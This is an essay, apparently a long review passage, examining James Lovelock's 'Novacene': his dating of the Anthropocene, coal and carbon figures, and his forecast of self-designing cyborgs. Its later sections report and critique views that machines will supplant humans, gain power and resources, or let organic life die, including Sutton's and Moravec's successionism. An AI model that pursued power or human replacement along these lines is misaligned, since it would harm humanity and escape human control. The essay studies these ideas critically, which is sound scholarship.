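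The vote does not show whether Lovelock was right, because he wanted to date a change in how people used energy, not define a geological epoch. A new epoch needs a marker that geologists can find in rocks, mud or ice of the same age all over the world, and one pump near Dudley left no such trace. Some geologists would rather call the Anthropocene an event, which can begin at different times in different places. Lovelock himself called Newcomen's engine the start of "a new geological event", but this does little to support the 1712 date, since an event of that kind has no exact starting year.

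Lovelock's own test for life on other planets, an unlikely mixture of gases in the air, also suggests a later date than 1712. In *A Rough Ride to the Future* he was pleased that Crutzen had used the same idea in treating chlorofluorocarbons as a sign that the Earth had entered a new age. Chemists invented those gases around 1930, and an observer studying the Earth's air in 1712 would have seen nothing new.

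### Coal and steam in figures

If the engine started a runaway process, coal use should have grown faster after 1712 than before. The historian E. A. Wrigley gives the following figures for England and Wales in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010):

| Decade | Coal burned (petajoules a year) | Coal's share of all energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 7 | 11% |
| 1700s | 84 | 50% |
| 1750s | 141 | 61% |
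| 1800s | 409 | 79% |
| 1850s | 1,689 | 92% |

(The last three rows are the decades beginning in 1750, 1800 and 1850, and "1700s" means 1700 to 1709.) Coal already supplied half the country's energy before Newcomen built his engine, mostly as heat for homes and workshops. Its use grew by about 1.8 per cent a year in the 140 years before 1700, but by only 1 per cent a year in the next half-century, when Newcomen's engine was spreading. Growth then rose to about 2.1 per cent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, and to 2.8 per cent over the next half-century. Lovelock could reply that growth would have stopped without the engine, because miners had already taken the easily reached coal. That is quite plausible, but if so, the engine at first sustained growth that was already under way, and growth sped up only decades later.

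Steam power spread slowly. The historians Kanefsky and Robey, cited by the University of Houston, found that England had built over 2,000 steam engines by 1800, fewer than 500 of them Watt's. Most power still came from waterwheels and windmills. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, some 150 years after Newcomen's engine.

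The atmosphere changed even more slowly. Ice cores show about 277 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the early eighteenth century, 283 in 1800, 296 in 1900 and 311 in 1950. Today the level is above 420. Britain mined about 3 million tons of coal a year around 1700. Burning coal at that rate would have taken roughly a thousand years to add one part per million, even if all the carbon dioxide had stayed in the air. Much of the early rise came from clearing forests.

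The first practical machine that turned heat into work dates from 1712, but that year is a poor date for any change in the planet. Lovelock's best defence is that a feedback is always small when it starts. That is true, but it means we can identify the start only in hindsight, and someone with the same hindsight could also choose the first coal mines or Watt's condenser.

### The engine and the awakening

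The date is also a problem because the cosmos had apparently woken up before then. In a passage of *Novacene* quoted by Resurgence, Lovelock wrote that the planet gained the capacity to know itself "just 300,000 years ago", when our species appeared. The book's opening chapter places the awakening much later, with the astronomers from Copernicus to Newton, but they too came before Newcomen's steam engine. Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687. *A Rough Ride to the Future* adds a date of about a million years ago, when our ancestors became the first animals to "harvest information", and then describes a massive increase in the harvest from about 1712.

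These dates fit together reasonably well if humans had the capacity to understand from the start, astronomers later used it, and the engine age then multiplied what people knew. Lovelock seems to have meant something like this, since he ends his discussion of the Anthropocene in *Novacene* with a "shout of joy" at the "colossal expansion" of knowledge, which implies that some knowledge already existed.

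Good evidence supports this reading. In the 1790s William Smith was surveying a route for a coal canal in Somerset when he saw that layers of rock always lay in the same order and that each had its own fossils. This helped geologists work out the Earth's history. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked what limits the work an engine can get from heat, and his answer led to the second law of thermodynamics, which applies to stars as well as engines. Around 1860 Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff heated substances in a coal-gas burner and compared the light with sunlight, which showed them what the Sun was made of. Wealth from coal also paid for many more scientists than farming societies could have supported.

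Newcomen's steam engine did not make humans knowers. Lovelock stressed that craftsmen, not scientists, started the Anthropocene, and that rational thought went back at least to ancient Greece. His contrast between craft and science is too strong, because the engine works only if air has weight, which Evangelista Torricelli had shown in the 1640s. Otto von Guericke had also used air pressure to drive a piston decades before Newcomen did. Their work may have helped to produce the engine, although we do not know whether Newcomen had heard of either man.

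### A crime against nature?

Lovelock called the Anthropocene a product of evolution and "an expression of nature", and he wanted readers to give up the idea that it is "a great crime against nature". In *A Rough Ride to the Future* he said that people had made a mistake on the scale of a planet but had no reason to feel guilty, because they had burned coal for its heat without knowing what it would do to the climate.

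The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who reviewed that book for the London Review of Books, thinks Lovelock saw the whole history as "a rather natural sequence". Living things buried carbon in the ground and filled the air with oxygen, and the carbon would burn once an animal evolved that was clever enough to bring the two together. Lovelock compared humans to the bacteria in a damp haystack, whose warmth helps to heat the hay until it bursts into flame. But Godfrey-Smith thinks what happens next will depend partly on the goals of people, who can think about what they want.

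Crist objects that Lovelock's account makes everything that happened seem inevitable and "leaves no room for justice". A fairly small part of humanity has done most of the damage, and if it all counts as nature, nobody has to ask who suffered for whose benefit. In *We Are Nature*, the philosopher Beth Lord is more sympathetic and sees a similarity to Spinoza, who thought humans were simply part of nature. But Crist could accept Spinoza's view, because everything people do is part of nature in this sense, including theft and murder, so being part of nature doesn't show that people did nothing wrong.

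The chemical story also leaves out people's choices. The historian Andreas Malm argues that British cotton manufacturers moved from water to steam after about 1830, even though water was cheaper, because steam let them build in towns, where workers were plentiful and easier to control. If he is right, the invention of a way to burn coal does not fully explain why its use spread.

Ignorance is a better defence than an appeal to nature, but it covers only part of the period. It fully excuses Newcomen. But by 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause, and by 1990 governments had a report on the subject from their own panel of scientists. People have released more than half of all fossil-fuel carbon dioxide since 1990.

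Lovelock also knew of a case in which governments had agreed to ban a pollutant, chlorofluorocarbons, once scientists had worked out what it was doing to the ozone layer. He recalled sitting next to Mario Molina, one of those scientists, at a meeting in Paris, where they agreed it was unfortunate that carbon dioxide, unlike chlorofluorocarbons, did not come from just six large companies. Having so many more sources makes carbon dioxide much harder to control, but the difficulty is political rather than chemical.

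## Passing the work of knowing to machines

Lovelock looked back cheerfully on the Anthropocene because he thought it had produced our successors. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* quotes his claim that humans had redeemed whatever harm they had done to the Earth by "acting simultaneously as parents and midwives to the cyborgs". These electronic beings would design and build themselves and take over the work of knowing.

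### From AlphaZero to cyborgs

Lovelock saw the first sign of them in AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017. An earlier program, AlphaGo, beat a professional go player in 2015 after learning partly from human games. AlphaZero learned go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) only by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it was better than any human at all three. In the extract from *Novacene* that Fisk reprinted, Lovelock points out that AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, while the best conventional program examined 70 million. He took this as a kind of intuition, and he thought AlphaZero was close to "absolute autonomy" from its makers.

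That goes too far. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules, the learning method and the aim of winning, and it could not decide to study something else. AlphaZero showed that a machine can discover things about a game that no person has taught it, but that is far from designing itself.

Lovelock argued that humans have to be the parents of electronic life because it cannot start by itself. He said in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that nature has no source of the necessary parts, such as ultrafine wires of pure, unbroken metal. If such parts could assemble themselves on a bare planet, he argued, electronic life would already have filled the universe.

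Lovelock expected cyborgs to think about 10,000 times faster than people, and he thought people were about 10,000 times faster than plants. He told BBC Science Focus that signals travel about 10,000 times faster along copper wire than along nerves. The real ratio is about two million even for the fastest nerves, which carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. The extract gives a million as the possible gain in theory and 10,000 as the practical figure, but includes no calculation, so the practical figure is best treated as a guess. Lovelock also departed from it when he wrote that a flight to Australia would seem to a cyborg to last 3,000 years. At 10,000 times our speed, a 24-hour flight would seem to last 27 years, and 3,000 years would require a factor of about a million.

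Fast thinking would not speed up everything a knower does. An astronomer looking for a planet like the Earth may have to wait a year for it to orbit its star once. A cyborg would have to wait just as long, and the year would feel like 10,000 years. The gain would be largest in mathematics and theory, which don't require waiting for events.

### Why Lovelock expected peace

Lovelock did not think the cyborgs would want to get rid of us, because "Gaia will keep the peace", as he put it in Nautilus. He argued that as the Sun grows hotter, cyborgs will need a cool Earth as much as we do, so they will protect the organic life that keeps it cool. He also expected them to keep humans as collaborators.

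Electronic beings would need a cool planet because of the ocean, according to Lovelock in *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from *Novacene*, although in theory they could stand 200°C. If the ocean's surface reached the forties, the water vapour it gave off would trap more heat and evaporate more water, causing runaway heating. The sea might eventually turn into supercritical steam, which is neither a gas nor a liquid and dissolves rock. He put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C, and elsewhere at about 50°C. The Earth's average is now about 15°C.

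Lovelock had tested the limit for organic life on himself. In the 1940s he and a colleague, Owen Lidwell, pressed a hot copper rod against their skin. At 60°C it burned them in a second and at 50°C in a minute, but below 50°C it did nothing in five minutes. But *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) describes a grass that survives 65°C on geothermal ground with the help of a fungus. So the two limits are not really "almost identical", as Lovelock said they were, but the difference hardly matters if a runaway greenhouse would destroy both kinds of life.

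The argument is much weaker for humans. As Meehan Crist notes in the London Review of Books, it is not clear that Gaia needs us to control the climate. Plants and plankton remove carbon dioxide, while people are currently adding it. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that we contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism, but he expected the cyborgs to be more intelligent than us. In the same interview he said they might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. If the mirrors worked well enough, the cyborgs might not need plants either.

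A shared interest in a cool planet does not guarantee cooperation, as humans have shown by burning coal. When Powell suggested that we are not keeping the Earth stable, Lovelock agreed that we were making mistakes. He also thought that the organism that leaves the most progeny succeeds, and that this would apply to cyborgs. A cyborg that used extra energy to copy itself would get all the benefit of the copies but suffer only a tiny share of the heating. Biologists had made much the same objection to Gaia. Lovelock could answer that cyborgs would see the danger and make rules, since he expected deliberate selection to replace natural selection. Peace would then depend on what the cyborgs want, and he said we can neither guess nor dictate what the long-term future with them will be like.

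Lovelock expected the peace between humans and cyborgs to be temporary. Cyborgs would have no use for oxygen and would find the Earth uncomfortably wet, so they might move to Mars or change the Earth to suit themselves. Once they were regulating the planet for their own kind, he wrote, "organic Gaia will probably die". He imagined they would grieve for humans no more than we grieve for our ancestor species. According to Appleyard, he expected the whole Novacene to last only about a century, because things would change so fast.

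### What the cosmos is for

Lovelock did not find this forecast bleak, because he thought humans had done their part in a much larger process. In the extract he calls "the conversion of all matter and radiation into information" the prime objective of the cosmos. He also describes the bit as "the fundamental particle from which the universe is formed", which Crist singles out as one of his more eyebrow-raising claims.

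A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so picking out one of the 64 squares on a chessboard takes six. In 1989 the physicist John Wheeler proposed that every physical thing ultimately derives from answers to yes-or-no questions, an idea he summed up as "it from bit". Lovelock's idea has a respectable precedent in Wheeler's, though Wheeler's was speculation when he proposed it.

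In *Lynn Margulis, Autopoietic Gaia, and the Novacene*, Bruce Clarke (2020), a scholar of literature and science, objects that Lovelock treats information as a substance "on a par with energy and matter", when it is a pattern. The same bit can be a magnetised spot on a disk, a voltage or a hole in a card, but it must have some physical form. If all matter and radiation turned into information, nothing would be left to hold it.

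Lovelock may have meant only that machines will rearrange matter so that it stores and processes information. But a cosmos full of information could still contain no understanding, because the amount of information is a poor measure of knowledge. A disk full of random digits holds at least as much information as a disk of the same size full of astronomy, and usually more, because the astronomy contains repetition.

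For the purpose itself Lovelock relied on *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the astronomer John Barrow and Frank Tipler, the physicist who argued that alien probes should already be here. The book sets out a family of principles that link the universe to the existence of observers:

- The weak principle holds that what we observe must be compatible with our being here to observe it.
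- The strong principle holds that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage.
- The final principle holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out.

The weak anthropic principle is useful but does not imply that the universe has a purpose. In *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, the philosopher Hallberg (1988) illustrates it with the age of the cosmos. Stars and evolution take so long to produce a brain that no brain could exist in a cosmos two billion years old. This leaves open whether the cosmos came about by chance or by design.

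For the universe to have a purpose, at least the strong anthropic principle must be true, and even that is not enough, because something can be unavoidable without being anybody's aim. Hallberg thinks the strong versions have no good basis in fact. Wheeler made the best attempt to supply one. He suggested that the universe becomes fully real only if it produces observers, since in quantum mechanics some events have no definite outcome until something registers them. Hallberg replies that life could evolve only through definite reactions between definite molecules, and that these took place long before there were any observers.

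The final anthropic principle is closest to Lovelock's view. Barrow and Tipler imagined self-copying machines spreading until life controlled all matter and had stored an infinite amount of information. Martin Gardner, reviewing their book in The New York Review of Books, suggested renaming it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle. In their scheme, the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion is speeding up, and there is no sign of a collapse.

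The final principle would also remove the urgency from Lovelock's story. He wrote that "the fate of the knowing cosmos hangs upon our response" to the arrival of the machines, but if knowing can never die out once it has begun, its fate doesn't depend on what we do. His claim that we are alone conflicts less with the principle, which requires intelligence to arise only once.

Lovelock was much less sure that humans have a purpose in the cosmos than that they are alone in it. In Nautilus he says that humans are preparing the next stage of evolution "if" Barrow and Tipler are right, and that turning the cosmos into information is "perhaps" the final objective of intelligent life. He told Mossman (2019) in a New Statesman interview that he sometimes wondered whether the universe intended to vanish "into a cloud of intelligence". When BBC Science Focus asked whether being the source of this intelligence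 would give humans a sense of meaning, he called it "sheer hubris" to think about such things and said that life was there to be enjoyed.

### Would the machines understand anything?

A knower has to reason about the cosmos as well as observe it. When Lovelock died in 2022, people could still doubt that machines could discover anything important by reasoning, but that doubt is no longer possible. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many hard problems. OpenAI released the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that its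 model had found, with no human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for a famous logic problem.

In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

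In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding, and that AI companies harm the field by using famous problems as a benchmark.

The declaration is a serious objection to measuring knowledge by counting solved problems, but it doesn't settle whether the machines understand their own proofs. People often get some understanding from these proofs. For example, Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. Whether the machines understand them depends on what we mean by understanding. If we mean being able to explain why a proof works,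 find the step that matters and use the idea on a different problem, then we can test a machine as we test a student, and a machine that passes has as good a claim to understanding as the student.

Lovelock's knowers have to observe, which mathematics does not require. But human astronomers mostly work from data that instruments collect, and a machine can analyse the same data. A bigger difference from Lovelock's forecast is that companies still build these systems and set them problems, so the systems may be knowers but are not yet what he called cyborgs.

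Someone might still feel that nothing is really known unless someone is aware of knowing it. Scholars disagree about whether a machine could have that awareness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) used scientific theories of consciousness to list the features a conscious system should have. They thought no system of the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. They assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on.

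The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects that assumption in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, particularly on how a living body constantly regulates itself to keep existing. On his view, better reasoning alone would not make a computer conscious, though machines that became more like living things might be. Lovelock's cyborgs would maintain and reproduce themselves, so they would be better candidates for consciousness than today's theorem-proving systems.

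Lovelock's forecast does not depend on machines being conscious, because he defines a knower as something that observes and reasons, whether or not it feels anything. His hopes, however, do seem to require conscious machines. He asked whether the entire cosmos was "destined to attain consciousness", and Appleyard reports that his great hope was for human consciousness to survive in the cosmos. If Seth is right and the cyborgs turn out to be unconscious, they could know the cosmos without fulfilling that hope.

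### If we are alone

Lovelock took comfort from the thought that cyborgs would go on knowing the cosmos after humans died out. Without such successors, he thought, nobody would be left to know it. This is comforting only if it matters that somebody knows the cosmos and makes no great difference who. People who care about friendship, music or their grandchildren may find little comfort in machines that excel at astronomy.

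Two philosophers draw a different conclusion from the possibility that we are alone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) argues that being alone would make protecting humanity even more important. If no other beings can act for moral reasons, only we can make the universe better on purpose, and our extinction would end that possibility, perhaps for good. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Guy Kahane (2014) argues that the size of the universe does not make us insignificant if the rest of it contains nothing of value. If we are the only intelligent life, we may have nearly all the value there is.

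Both arguments depend on more than our being unique, since a uniquely shaped pebble is not precious. Kahane has to assume that intelligent life is valuable in itself, and Ord has to assume that moral agents can do great good. Most people would accept both assumptions. Neither Kahane nor Ord has to be certain that we are alone, because even a fair chance that we are increases what we stand to lose.

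To get from there to the survival of humans in particular, we need another premise: that machines could not adequately replace us. Ord does not assume this. He uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we might create. His disagreement with Lovelock is therefore narrower than it looks, and depends on what the cyborgs would be like. Ord could count them as part of humanity's future if they were conscious and cared about right and wrong, but Lovelock predicted only that they would be clever.

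Lovelock's view had once been closer to Ord's. In the 2016 essay that Johnston reported, he wrote that the most important thing was to save ourselves "and, above all, our ability to think". Three years later he was content for that ability to go on without us, because he had come to believe that machines could do the thinking. He doesn't seem to have found a new reason to care less about humans.

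### Others who welcome successors

Before Lovelock, the roboticist Hans Moravec also saw intelligent machines as our children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected humans to benefit from the machines' work for a while. Then the machines would leave to seek their fortunes, like grown-up children, and we, their aged parents, would quietly fade away. This is very close to *Novacene*, except that Lovelock relied on a shared need for a cool planet to keep humans and machines together.

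The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which AlphaZero learned. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a more political argument. He said that nobody is in a position to decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He regards the change from life that reproduces to designed beings as one of the great stages of the universe, and thinks we should be proud to have brought it about. His argument does not depend on humans being the only intelligent life in the galaxy. But it shows at most that machines will take over, not that we should be proud of it.

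Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, is suspicious of how comforting such views are. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues that because it is painful to believe that AI is advancing quickly and may be very dangerous, people will be drawn to ideas that make our replacement seem good, heroic or inevitable, and that these ideas will spread whether or not they are true. This is a good reason to check Moravec's and Sutton's arguments more carefully than we would if their conclusions were unwelcome, though it doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

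Lovelock despaired about the climate, and he had no AI work of his own to justify. Mossman recalls him saying in 2008 that we could do nothing about climate change, but eleven years later he thought artificial beings could. In the London Review of Books, Crist's most charitable reading of *Novacene* is that Lovelock believed humanity was doomed and was trying to make sense of his life.
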